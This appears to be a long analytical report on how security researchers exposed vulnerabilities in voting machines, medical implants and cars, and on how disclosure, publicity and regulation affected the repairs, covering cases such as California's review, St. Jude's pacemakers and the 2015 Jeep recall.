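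Bowen announced her decision at 11:45 p.m. on 3 August, 15 minutes before the state deadline, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. She withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions, Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reported. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day they could use only one per polling place, for voters with disabilities. They had to count every vote from those machines by hand. Hart's electronic machines, which used a dial instead of a touchscreen, could stay in general use under stricter security and auditing rules, as could all three vendors' paper-ballot scanners. Counties had to reinstall the software on every machine and stop using modems and wireless connections.

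The decision affected 21 counties most. It would have been far more disruptive in Maryland or Georgia than in California, where at least two-thirds of those who voted in November 2006 had already used paper ballots.

### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, ran a similar study, called EVEREST, over nine weeks from October to December 2007. It covered voting systems from Hart, ES&S and Premier, the new name of Diebold's voting business. Three university teams had source code for the systems they tested, while a security company, MicroSolved, attacked all three systems without it. Counties lent the machines, and twelve election officials, six from each party, reviewed the reports.

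The universities' review of ES&S was the first in-depth security study of that vendor's system. The testers found that a voter could recalibrate an ES&S touchscreen in about a minute, so that it blocked votes for one candidate or recorded them for another. Someone left alone with Hart's polling-place scanner for 60 seconds could replace all its software. The testers also found serious new problems in Premier's system, as well as problems that earlier reviews had reported. MicroSolved also found serious vulnerabilities in every system, though Premier's did well in the network tests.

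A separate contractor, SysTest, concluded that the state did not know which software versions its counties were running. This was a problem for security and for certification, because a certificate covers only the version a laboratory tested.

Brunner recommended that Ohio drop its direct-recording machines and stop counting votes at polling places. Voters would fill in paper ballots, and counties would scan them centrally. The central computers were vulnerable too, but fewer people could reach them, and the paper would be available for a recount. The plan needed money and new laws, and it came soon after the last purchase of machines, which about half of Ohio's counties had first used in May 2006.

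### India and Washington, D.C.

India had about 1.4 million paperless machines, built by two government-owned companies, and election authorities called them "tamperproof" and "perfect", according to Boing Boing's *India's e-voting machines vulnerable to fraud* (2010). The authorities refused to give independent researchers access, citing secrecy and intellectual property. In 2009 the Election Commission publicly challenged Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, to show that the machines could be tampered with. It then withheld them at the last minute, as Prasad, Halderman and Gonggrijp recount in *About the Authors*.

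An anonymous source gave the three a machine instead. It was much simpler than a Diebold touchscreen, and people had praised it for that. *India's EVMs are Vulnerable to Fraud* describes how they replaced one small part with a look-alike that could receive wireless instructions to shift a share of the votes to a chosen candidate. Election officials could not easily have ruled out malicious software either, because the chips that held the original program did not let anyone read it back and check it, according to the University of Michigan's *India's electronic voting machines are vulnerable to attack*.

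Prasad had no promise of safe harbor. Four months after publication, police arrested him over the anonymous source and held him for seven days (CITP's *Electronic Voting Researcher Arrested Over Anonymous Source*).

In 2010, Washington, D.C. invited the public to attack a trial of internet voting, and a team from the University of Michigan took control of the system. This was the only public intrusion test of the period. Its result was harder to dismiss as a laboratory exercise because an attacker could reach the system from anywhere without passing a poll worker.

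### Would seals and procedures have stopped the attacks?

Vendors mostly objected that testers had worked under conditions no real attacker would have. Diebold answered the Princeton study by saying local officials protected every machine with security tape and numbered seals. After the California review, Hart complained that testers had "unfettered access" to documents and source code, and Sequoia called the procedures "unrealistic".

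The three Ohio election officials who reviewed the universities' work made the objection in more detail. They called its language "over-hyped" and wanted a rating of how likely each attack was. They also pointed out that researchers had tested ballot secrecy with a stack of ten ballots, when 350 would have been realistic. Even so, they rated every part of the report above 4 out of 5 for overall quality.

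The complaint about source code is the easiest to answer, because MicroSolved broke into all three of Ohio's systems without it. ABC News also quoted the California report as finding that attackers could defeat Sequoia's machines without source code. An attacker could also get the code by stealing it, buying it or working for the vendor.

The complaint about procedures deserves more weight. California's red teams deliberately made no assumptions about safeguards outside the machines (Bishop 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*), so their success does not show that an attack would have succeeded in a well-run election. The officials were also right that the researchers gave no probabilities. The Ohio teams had excluded them from their study.

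But researchers had considered the procedures. The Princeton researchers replied on the blog Freedom to Tinker that their paper discussed seals and explained why they would not stop the attacks. Balzarotti and colleagues could remove many of the seals they tested without leaving a trace, or get around them by undoing a few screws. They opened one scanner's lock with a paper clip. Counties often delivered machines a week or more before an election and left them in places such as a school gym or an official's garage. The Ohio teams looked for procedures to fix each problem and in many cases found no practical ones.

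The answer therefore differs from attack to attack. The table sets six of them against the safeguard most likely to help.

| Attack | Safeguard | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting repeatedly with a homemade card (Kohno and colleagues) | Comparing the number of votes with the number of voters who signed in | Partly. Officials would notice extra votes but could not tell which ones to remove |
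| Changing results sent over a phone line (Kohno and colleagues) | Checking them against the memory cards | Yes, unless someone had also altered the cards |
| Installing vote-stealing software in a minute (Feldman and colleagues) | Seals and locked storage | Against some outsiders, if the seals were good and somebody checked them |
| Infecting machines from the county office (Balzarotti and colleagues) | Testing machines before the election | No. The software behaved normally during tests |
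| Recalibrating a touchscreen (Ohio Secretary of State) | Poll workers watching voters | Probably not. It looks much like ordinary voting |
| Swapping a part in an Indian machine (Prasad and colleagues) | Guards and seals | It would limit how many machines an outsider could reach, but not stop an insider |

Procedures work best against attacks that an outsider must repeat at every machine, and worst against insiders and self-spreading software. They also do little to repair the damage. If an official finds a broken seal on a paperless machine after the polls close, the county can only accept or discard the machine's votes, because there is no other record to count.

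Defenders of the machines also argued that if people were trying to hack elections, somebody would have noticed failed attempts. Someone replied on Freedom to Tinker that the lack of evidence was meaningless. That goes too far, since clumsy attackers do leave traces and nobody had produced any. But the Princeton program erased its own traces, so a lack of evidence was less reassuring with these machines than it would be with paper.

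### From paperless machines to paper

The researchers recommended much the same remedy, a paper record that voters could check and officials could count. Kohno and colleagues had asked for one in 2003. A paper record lets officials discover and correct a wrong count whatever caused it, though it does not make the software secure. This works only if officials compare the paper with the electronic totals. In late 2007, just 16 states required voter-checked paper records with an audit after each election, according to Bishop and Wagner.

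Some states, like Ohio, first attached printers to their touchscreen machines. This was a weaker remedy than hand-marked ballots. Balzarotti and colleagues cite experiments in which voters seldom read the printout carefully, and their own attack could cancel a correct printout after the voter had left. Researchers later raised similar doubts about ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreen machines that print the voter's choices on a paper ballot.

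Hacking tests were only one reason for the change. In November 2006, electronic machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for either candidate on 17,846 ballots in a congressional race, 14.9% of the total. The winning margin was 369 votes. There was no paper record to show whether voters had skipped the race or the machines had failed to record their votes.

Partisan distrust added to the pressure. The Ohio report traces much of the campaigning against the machines to a voting-machine executive's written statement that he intended to deliver the state for a presidential candidate in 2004. It also lists documented malfunctions and doubts about laboratories that vendors chose and paid.

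The research had its clearest direct effect in California, where Bowen restricted the touchscreens within days of receiving the findings. Elsewhere, its influence is harder to separate from that of failed elections and public distrust, partly because all three led to demands for paper. In *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026*, Gibson (2026) writes that most other states retired their paperless machines because researchers had exposed the vulnerabilities and nobody could independently audit the results. By October 2026, Louisiana was the only state still using paperless machines statewide on election day, and it expected to award a contract for new equipment at the end of the year.

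## 2008 to 2026: medical devices

Counties could replace insecure touchscreens with paper ballots, but patients with insecure pacemakers still need the device. Replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, and even updating its software carries a small risk. Anyone who finds a vulnerability in such a device therefore has to weigh the risk of fixing it against the risk of an attack.

### Why the devices have a radio and are hard to repair

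A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can also deliver a shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm. Doctors need to read these devices' data and adjust their settings for years after implantation, and a radio lets them do so without another operation. In the clinic, they use a special computer called a programmer. At home, a bedside monitor or a phone passes the data on, because most implants cannot connect to the internet directly, according to *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations*. The monitor saves patients some trips to the clinic, but it also gives attackers another device to study, one they can get without surgery. Hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a set rate, connect to networks so that staff can program them remotely.

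Strong security is difficult to fit into an implant. Encryption and identity checks use power, and replacing a flat battery requires another operation. A strict lock might also keep out an emergency doctor who has never seen the patient. Repairs are slow as well. ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* notes that makers may need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before releasing an update. Some repairs also require hardware changes. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps would need them, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page.

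### Defibrillators and drug pumps

*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes the first academic attack on an implantable defibrillator, a model that had been on the US market since 2003. The researchers included Tadayoshi Kohno, who had earlier analysed Diebold's voting software. They used an oscilloscope and a software radio, which can imitate many kinds of transmitter, to work out part of the protocol that the defibrillator and its external programmer used to communicate. They then sent their own commands. *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008) reports that the attackers could read the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off the device's treatments, and make it induce fibrillation, the chaotic heart rhythm that a defibrillator is meant to stop.

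The researchers were careful not to frighten patients. Schneier's *Hacking Medical Devices* quotes questions and answers in which they called the risk low and said nobody should refuse a defibrillator because of their report. They knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack, and said an attacker would need technical sophistication as well as bad intent. They also proposed "zero-power" defences, which would not drain the implant's battery.

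The industry was slow to learn the lesson of 2008. In March 2019, the FDA warned that the radio link of certain Medtronic defibrillators had no encryption and no way to check who was sending commands (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). The agency still advised patients to keep using the devices.

In May 2015 the FDA issued its first cybersecurity warning about a particular product, after an independent researcher had published vulnerabilities in two LifeCare infusion pumps made by Hospira. An intruder could make the pumps give a patient too much or too little of a drug. That July, Hospira and a researcher confirmed that someone could also reach another Hospira pump, the Symbiq, through a hospital's network. The FDA advised hospitals to isolate the LifeCare pumps from the internet and from untrusted networks. In this case publication helped users protect themselves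 before a patch existed, though hospitals that disconnected their pumps lost the convenience they had bought them for.

An outside security firm reported vulnerabilities in a family of Medtronic insulin pumps in August 2018, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?*. A nearby attacker could have changed a pump's settings to deliver too much or too little insulin, either of which can be dangerous. No update could fix the problem, so a recall in June 2019 covered 11 models. Patients wear these pumps outside the body and could exchange them without surgery, but they had to keep using the old ones until replacements arrived.

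### St. Jude Medical and the short seller

In all these cases the researchers gained at most a reputation or a consulting client. But in the case of St. Jude Medical, a large American maker of heart implants, somebody stood to profit from the company's loss.

A security company called MedSec had studied St. Jude's implants and the Merlin@home transmitter, the bedside monitor that collected their data. It bought a device programmer and a transmitter on eBay. MedSec's researchers found the code that the programmer used to prove its identity to an implant, and copied it onto the transmitter. They said this allowed a cheap home monitor to reprogram a defibrillator. They also reported that a certain mix of radio traffic could make a pacemaker stop responding to the transmitter, which they called a crash.

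MedSec took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, without telling St. Jude or the FDA. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. Muddy Waters and MedSec published the allegations in August 2016, when no repair was available. St. Jude disputed them and sued for defamation in federal court in Minnesota, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

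The evidence partly supported each side. A group of researchers who tried to reproduce the crash could interrupt the radio link, possibly because the device was protecting its battery, but the pacemaker's essential functions continued. The evidence for the reprogramming claim was stronger. On 9 January 2017, after what Citeline's *FDA Recommends Security Patch For St. Jude Wireless Cardiac Devices* called "months of bickering", the FDA warned that an intruder could use the transmitter to alter an implant. St. Jude released a patch that installed automatically on the transmitter over the internet.

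By then Abbott had bought St. Jude and inherited the harder job of repairing the implants. On 29 August 2017, the FDA announced new firmware (built-in software) for the pacemakers. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reprints the notice. The FDA had confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could change a pacemaker's commands, run down its battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The new firmware required any device that contacted the pacemaker to prove it had permission. The update covered 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and ITPro counted another 280,000 abroad. The FDA treated it as a recall but advised against removing any pacemakers.

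CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credited MedSec with the findings, and a third company checked that the new firmware worked. In April 2018 the FDA announced a similar update for Abbott's defibrillators, according to the American Hospital Association (2018). The update also dealt with batteries that ran down too early, which the FDA considered unrelated to the hacking claims. Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* reported that Abbott had recently settled the case against Muddy Waters.

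### Should anyone profit from a falling share price?

The best argument for MedSec's choice is that somebody has to pay for security research. A researcher who reports a vulnerability to a company without a bug bounty may get nothing, or may be threatened with legal action. A short seller will pay for good evidence and can afford to defend it in court. It also has a reason to check the evidence, since it can lose money and damage its reputation if the report is false. The publicity puts pressure on directors who might ignore an email from a stranger, and investors arguably have a right to know that a company's main products are insecure.

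A short seller profits most when the company is unprepared. If MedSec had used coordinated disclosure, telling St. Jude first and waiting, the company could have announced the problem together with a repair, and the shares might hardly have moved. A bug bounty also rewards serious findings, but the researcher gets paid whether or not the public panics. A short seller has an incentive to make a vulnerability sound as alarming as possible, and the disputed crash illustrates why this matters. The patients carried the risk but had no say in the disclosure.

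The share price is also a poor way to identify careless companies when their competitors have similar problems. The security firm WhiteScope examined pacemaker systems from the four biggest makers and found thousands of outdated software components in every maker's programming devices, according to FDAnews' *Cardiac Devices Pose Cybersecurity Challenges, Study Finds*. Investors who sold St. Jude's shares to buy a rival's might not have been choosing a company with more secure devices.

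It is hard to tell whether the pressure sped up the repair. The transmitter patch took more than four months and the pacemaker firmware took a year, both longer than the standard disclosure deadlines of 45 days at CERT/CC and 90 days at Project Zero. A private report would have given St. Jude a head start, but under either deadline the details would still have come out while every implant was vulnerable. That is a good reason to allow more time for implants than for browsers. It does not justify giving the vendor no time, and MedSec did not need to do so to pay for the research.

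### The risk of the repair

The pacemaker update took about three minutes and required a clinic visit. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA published the rates at which St. Jude's earlier firmware updates had gone wrong. The last column below shows those rates multiplied by the 465,000 American pacemakers.

| What goes wrong | Share of updates | Expected cases in 465,000 updates |
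|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working altogether | 0.003% | 14 |

If every patient had taken the update, about 14 of their pacemakers would have stopped working. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack.

The update has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of disabling a patient's pacemaker. Even if it blocks every attack, it makes the patient safer only if the chance that an attacker would otherwise disable the pacemaker during the rest of its life is higher than that. Across all 465,000 patients, attackers would have to disable more than about 14 pacemakers without the update for it to be justified.

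The record up to 2017 suggested a lower rate than that. When an event has not happened in *N* cases, statisticians often use 3/*N* as a rough upper limit for its true rate, with 95% confidence. For 465,000 pacemakers, that limit is about three attacks over the period in which people were watching for them, so on these numbers the update looks more dangerous than the vulnerability.

But the rule assumes that attacks are independent and that somebody would notice them, and neither assumption is safe here. A person with a working exploit could use it on many patients, and doctors might easily attribute a sabotaged pacemaker to an ordinary fault or a failing heart. The past is also a weak guide once the vulnerability is public. A failed update is also less dangerous than an attack, because a clinician is present when it happens, while an attack could come when the patient was alone. The FDA suggested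 that patients who depended on constant pacing should have the update where staff could provide a temporary pacemaker. Fourteen pacemakers disabled by the update would therefore probably mean far fewer than 14 deaths, and the update could be worthwhile even if attackers would have disabled fewer than 14.

The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, who were to consider the age of the device and how much the patient depended on it. Most patients did not take the update. Cardiovascular Business describes a review by Bryce Alexander and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada that cites two studies. In one, a quarter of 10,854 patients chose the update. In the other, a Canadian study, six of 155 patients (3.9%) did. Younger patients and those with newer implants were more likely to accept, which makes sense, since they had more years of exposure ahead of them. Alexander and colleagues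 thought it had been hard for doctors to know what to advise with so little data.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites what seems to be the larger of these studies and adds that no patient's pacing failed. This is reassuring about common problems but is weak evidence about the rare one, a dead pacemaker. At the FDA's rate of 0.003%, about 2,700 updates would produce 0.08 dead pacemakers on average, so a study of this size would most likely find none even if that rate was right.

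If a quarter of all American patients accepted the update, it would have disabled three or four pacemakers and left nearly 350,000 unrepaired. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the remote patch reached nearly 100% of transmitters in active use, while only 24% of eligible implants had received new firmware. Remote updates for implants would presumably have closed much of this gap. But an implant that accepts new firmware from a bedside monitor gives an attacker a more powerful target, and any failed update would happen in the patient's home.

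### What the FDA and Congress now require

The FDA was already working on rules for devices in use when the St. Jude dispute began, and it finished them during the dispute. *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) asks makers to adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and to acknowledge researchers' reports of vulnerabilities. Makers should then judge how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly a patient could be harmed. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the FDA calls it controlled, and the maker can usually issue a routine patch without asking the agency first. Otherwise the risk is uncontrolled, and the maker must reduce and report it.

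The FDA offered makers an incentive to act quickly. It would not insist on a formal report of an uncontrolled risk if four conditions held:

- The maker knows of no deaths or serious injuries linked to the vulnerability.
- Within 30 days of learning about it, the maker tells customers, suggests temporary protections and plans a repair.
- Within 60 days, the maker tests a repair and distributes it.
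- The maker belongs to an organisation through which companies share information about threats.

These are conditions for avoiding paperwork, so a maker that needs longer does not automatically break a rule. The FDA also wrote that protective measures should not add more risk to the device's safety than the original vulnerability. Pacemaker patients had to make that comparison eight months later. The guidance is not binding, but Citeline's *US Lawmakers Praise FDA Tips On Coordinated Vulnerability Programs For Device Cybersecurity* reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives presented the FDA's advice on disclosure as a model for other industries.

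Congress turned part of this advice into law in December 2022, effective March 2023. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, requires a company seeking permission to sell an internet-capable device to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including coordinated disclosure. The company must also provide patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary problems and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists every component in the device's software. When somebody finds a vulnerability in a widely used component, as happened with the Log4j logging library in 2021, the maker can use the list to see quickly which products contain it.

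The law applies when a company submits an application, so it mostly doesn't cover devices already in hospitals and in patients unless the maker applies again. It requires makers to have a way of receiving reports, but it does not give outsiders permission to test. They get that permission partly from a copyright exemption that covers medical devices.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how the agency applies section 524B. The guidance was reissued in February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. It adds no technical requirements and mainly updates references to the agency's rules on quality management, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). The guidance is non-binding, though Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advised companies to check their practices against it. Industry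 and patient groups have urged the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on surgical robots, as RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reported.

It is impossible to say how much harm these rules have prevented, because no harm is on record. Menon counted 18 FDA cybersecurity warnings between June 2013 and January 2025 and rated 17 of them as concerning high-severity vulnerabilities. In all 18 cases, the FDA knew of no injuries or deaths and no deliberate attacks on devices in clinical use. Alexander and colleagues concluded that implants are hackable only in "extremely narrow and difficult-to-reproduce circumstances". That is a fair conclusion about implants, because an attacker usually has to approach one patient at a time. It offers less reassurance about hospital pumps and monitors, which share a network.

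### The Biohacking Village

Device makers have also begun to invite hackers to test their products. The Biohacking Village at DEF CON runs a Device Lab with devices lent by their makers. The village's *Call for Devices* tells visitors to bring software radios and device manuals. It expects anyone who tests a device to follow the maker's coordinated disclosure policy and to report findings where possible. The makers therefore choose the equipment and have a large say over publication. The village says that patients, clinicians, regulators and hospital administrators attend, as well as hackers and makers. It also holds a contest in which teams defend a simulated hospital from an attack that grows worse over the weekend.

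Abbott was among the companies that took part in 2019, two years after it inherited the St. Jude dispute. According to Abbott's *Device Cybersecurity* (2019), the company joined #WeHeartHackers, an FDA-led campaign to bring makers and researchers together, and helped build a mock hospital in the village. Having patients or doctors nearby may help hackers understand why a pump cannot require a password in an emergency.

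The lab does find real vulnerabilities. By 2025 one regular tester, Michael Aguilar, had eight entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities from his work there, according to his biography for DEF CON's four-day course *Medical Device Penetration Testing* (2025). This suggests that a few skilled regulars may account for much of what an open event finds. Aguilar taught the course with Alex Delifer, and both had won the village's contest. The village's 2025 programme also included talks on patient safety, AI and cryptography, according to Conference Intel's *Biohacking Village @ DEF CON 33*.

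The makers who lend devices are probably those most willing to hear about problems, so the lab's findings don't represent the industry well. A company that doesn't want to hear about problems can decline to lend devices, and researchers then have to buy its products second-hand, as MedSec did.

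## 2010 to 2026: cars

Researchers could buy the cars they wanted to attack, so they did not need a state review or the manufacturer's help. They did have to decide whether to name the manufacturer and how much to tell the public. Two teams took control of cars remotely, one by 2011 and the other in 2015. Only the second team publicly named the manufacturer, in a magazine. These two cases are the closest thing there is to a test of whether publicity gets cars repaired sooner.

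### How a radio could reach the brakes

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units. One runs the engine, another the anti-lock brakes, and others the locks, the wipers and the radio. They exchange messages over shared wires, usually a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. These messages let a car tighten the seat belts when it predicts a crash, or turn up the radio as it gains speed.

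The designers of these networks assumed that every connected computer belonged there. Each computer broadcasts its messages to all the others, and nothing in a basic CAN message proves who sent it, so the brake computer cannot reliably distinguish a collision-avoidance system's command from an attacker's imitation. Makers often divide the network into several buses, but a few computers connect to more than one bus and can pass messages between them. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues report in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* that makers had often separated the buses to manage traffic, not necessarily for security. In the car they tested, an attacker who controlled any one computer could control the rest.

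This mattered little while outsiders could not reach the wires. Then carmakers added music players that read computer files, Bluetooth for hands-free calls, and cellular modems that call for help after a crash. All of these accept data from outside the car, and in many models they connect to the internal network.

### The unnamed sedan

Stefan Savage and Tadayoshi Kohno led the first team, from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego. Kohno had earlier worked on the studies of Diebold's voting software and the implantable defibrillator. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher and colleagues reported that once they had a connection inside the car, they could kill the engine, falsify the speedometer, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did. Critics replied that an attacker who could get inside a car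 could just as well cut the brake lines.

Checkoway and colleagues, who were largely the same people, called that criticism justifiable and set out to answer it. Their car was a moderately priced sedan, one of between 100,000 and 200,000 that the maker built that year. They copied the software out of its control units, looked for programming errors and built working attacks, all of which gave them complete control of the car's computer systems. They found several ways in:

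- A doctored song on a CD played normally on a computer but sent the attackers' messages when the car played it.
- A device that mechanics plug into cars accepted commands from anyone on the same Wi-Fi network. The researchers wrote a program that spread from one such device to the next and could infect every car a garage serviced.
- The Bluetooth system could be attacked through a driver's infected phone. An attacker without one could guess the pairing code, which took between a quarter of an hour and 13.5 hours in three trials.
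- The car had a phone number, and the researchers could take it over by calling.

The phone attack exploited two mistakes. The car's modem software accepted packets of up to 1,024 bytes, but the program that received them was written for only about 100, so a long packet could overwrite nearby memory and run the attackers' code. Sending one took about 14 seconds over the slow connection, and the car hung up after 12 unless the caller proved its identity. The identity check was also faulty, because for about one in 256 of the random challenges that the car issued, it accepted a wrong answer in the right format. A laptop could keep calling until it got such a challenge, extend the time limit, and call again with the exploit. The researchers also carried out the attack by dialling from an office phone and playing a recording into it from an iPod.

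Once inside, they could follow the car's location, record conversations in the cabin, and unlock the doors and start the engine for an accomplice. They also made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart respond to a single command. For safety, the command only made the cars chime.

Almost all the vulnerabilities were where one company's software connected to another's. Carmakers buy control units from suppliers much as they buy mechanical parts, and often do not receive the source code. Savage later said that nobody has all of a car's source code, according to UC San Diego's *Stefan Savage Addresses Auto Security Vulnerabilities at USENIX Enigma Conference*. Even a careful carmaker would therefore have struggled to find these vulnerabilities by reading its own software.

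The papers did not name the car or give enough detail for others to repeat the attacks. The researchers contacted the industry before publishing. Kohno explained in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* that they saw a problem across the whole industry. Naming one company might have suggested that its rivals' cars were safer, which nobody had shown. The car was a General Motors model with the company's OnStar system, and the team had told GM and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about the attacks in 2010 (SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*).

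### The Jeep on the highway

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wanted more people to study cars, so they published the kinds of details that university researchers had withheld. With a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they attacked a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, named both, and released their tools and the exact messages they had sent. The makers answered that the attacks needed a wired connection to the car, and Toyota said it focused on preventing remote attacks.

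Miller and Valasek took this as a challenge. They compared the designs of many models and picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee because its radio connected to both internal buses and it had features, such as automatic parking, that let a computer turn the wheel. Valasek and Miller (2015) describe the attack step by step in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. A communications port on the Jeep's Uconnect radio had been left open by mistake, and anyone who could reach it could run commands without a password. The radio's main chip could not send the messages they needed to the car's network, but it could rewrite the software of a second chip that could. They first expected to need the car's Wi-Fi, but then found that they could also reach the port over Sprint's cellular network, which gave them access to Jeeps anywhere in the United States.

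The researchers could disable the Jeep's brakes or take over its steering only at low speed, because most control units ignore a mechanic's diagnostic commands when the car is moving faster than five or ten miles an hour. The Jeep also handled contradictory messages better than the Prius had. When real and forged braking commands arrived together, the Prius followed whichever came more often, while the Jeep switched off its collision-prevention system.

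In July 2015 they demonstrated the attack on Andy Greenberg, a writer for Wired, who had agreed to drive the Jeep on a highway in St. Louis. PBS News Hour reported that they remotely turned up the stereo and switched on the wipers. They also cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

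The other drivers on the road with the Jeep had not agreed to the test, and a car that loses power in fast traffic can cause a crash. A test track would have proved the same thing. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, called the drive a stunt and worried that the storytelling would eclipse the message. Miller's defence, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers*, was that a public talk and a news story are what "makes them really do something". That is an argument for having a reporter in the car, but it does not explain why the car had to be on a public highway. The universities' chiming cars show that researchers could prove remote control without endangering anyone.

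### The recall

Wired published its article on 21 July. Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had released a software update five days earlier, but owners had to install it themselves or visit a dealer. On 23 July Sprint finished blocking the open port nationwide, which protected cars from long-distance attack without their owners having to do anything. The next day Fiat Chrysler announced a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. Fox News called it the first recall prompted by hacking.

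The company said it had found no defect. FCA US's *Statement* (2015), from its American arm, said the attack had required extensive technical knowledge and "prolonged physical access to a subject vehicle". Developing the exploit did require both, but Miller and Valasek could then use it on Jeeps they had never touched.

Valasek said there would have been no recall without the article. The chronology that FCA US (2015) submitted to the regulator partly supports him. NHTSA asked for a recall on the day the article appeared, but a company committee had decided a week earlier to offer free updates and write to every affected owner. The article therefore probably turned an update that the company called a product improvement into a safety recall monitored by the regulator. It did not lead to the update itself, which the researchers may have helped to bring about by warning the company in March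 that they would present their findings in August.

The chronology also records that Fiat Chrysler knew about the open port before the researchers did. A security company hired by Fiat Chrysler or its supplier found the port in January 2014, and Miller and Valasek rediscovered it and reported it nine months later. The private test led the supplier to close the port on new cars from July 2014, but older cars stayed exposed for another year, until their owners got an update in July 2015.

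Owners responded far better than pacemaker patients had. The table uses figures from FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) to show the share of recalled vehicles that the company had dealt with, including those that turned out not to need the repair.

| Report filed | Vehicles dealt with | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
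| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Even so, more than 60% of the vehicles were still on the list in October 2015, two months after Miller and Valasek had presented their method in detail. Sprint's block made publication tolerable because an attacker could no longer search for victims across the country and had to be close to an unrepaired car, using its Wi-Fi or a small cellular base station.

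NHTSA looked for signs that anyone had used the vulnerability and found 30 complaints or reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the Wired article, according to *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*. Most concerned radios, navigation or air conditioning, and the agency could not confirm hacking in any of them. Publicity evidently led some owners to blame hackers for ordinary faults. NHTSA closed the inquiry in its *ODI Resume* (2016), judging that the repairs appeared to have removed remote access to the car's controls.

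### Did publicity make the difference?

GM had taken much longer. In 2011 it worked with the phone company Verizon to stop OnStar units from connecting to any server except GM's own, but the block failed, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. In late 2014 GM began sending cars a complete repair as an over-the-air update (Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*).

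| | GM's OnStar | Fiat Chrysler's Uconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tell the maker | Spring 2010 | October 2014 |
| Public learns which maker it is | 2015 | July 2015 |
| Repair for cars already sold | Late 2014 to early 2015 | July 2015 |
| Time from report to repair | Nearly five years | Nine months |

In 2010 Koscher thought the industry was not ready to make a quick repair, but after watching GM he came to favour going public. Comparing GM with Fiat Chrysler supports his view, though how much faster Fiat Chrysler was depends on the starting date. Its repair came 18 months after its contractor discovered the flaw, nine months after the researchers' first report, and about two months after they explained, in May 2015, that the attack worked over the cellular network.

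Publicity was only one of several differences between the GM and Fiat Chrysler cases. In 2010 hardly anyone in the industry had prepared for an attack of this kind, and *Wired* (2015) attributes GM's delay more to that than to negligence. By 2015 carmakers had had five years of warnings. Fiat Chrysler also had a head start, because its supplier had already closed the port on new cars, and Sprint's network block worked where Verizon's had not. The two cases also differed less in publicity than they seem to. Both teams told the carmaker first, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed the OnStar attack in February 2015, about when GM was finishing its repair. GM may have hurried because it expected the broadcast.

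In a third case, Miller and Valasek named Ford and Toyota in 2013 and published everything, yet neither company contacted them, according to SC Magazine's *Researchers shed light on car hacking*. Publicity achieved little when the makers could say that an attacker had to be sitting in the car. A named maker may act quickly only if the attack also works from a distance.

Even a longer list of famous cases would make private disclosure look worse than it is, because its failures become public much more often than its successes. When a maker quietly repairs a vulnerability within weeks of a private report, newspapers may have nothing to write about. The two cases still show that a private report with no deadline left millions of cars vulnerable for years, even though the regulator knew. GM would have struggled to meet a deadline like Project Zero's in 2010, but a deadline of a year or two would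 have given it a reason to try again soon after the Verizon block failed.

### Bounties, contests and approval rules

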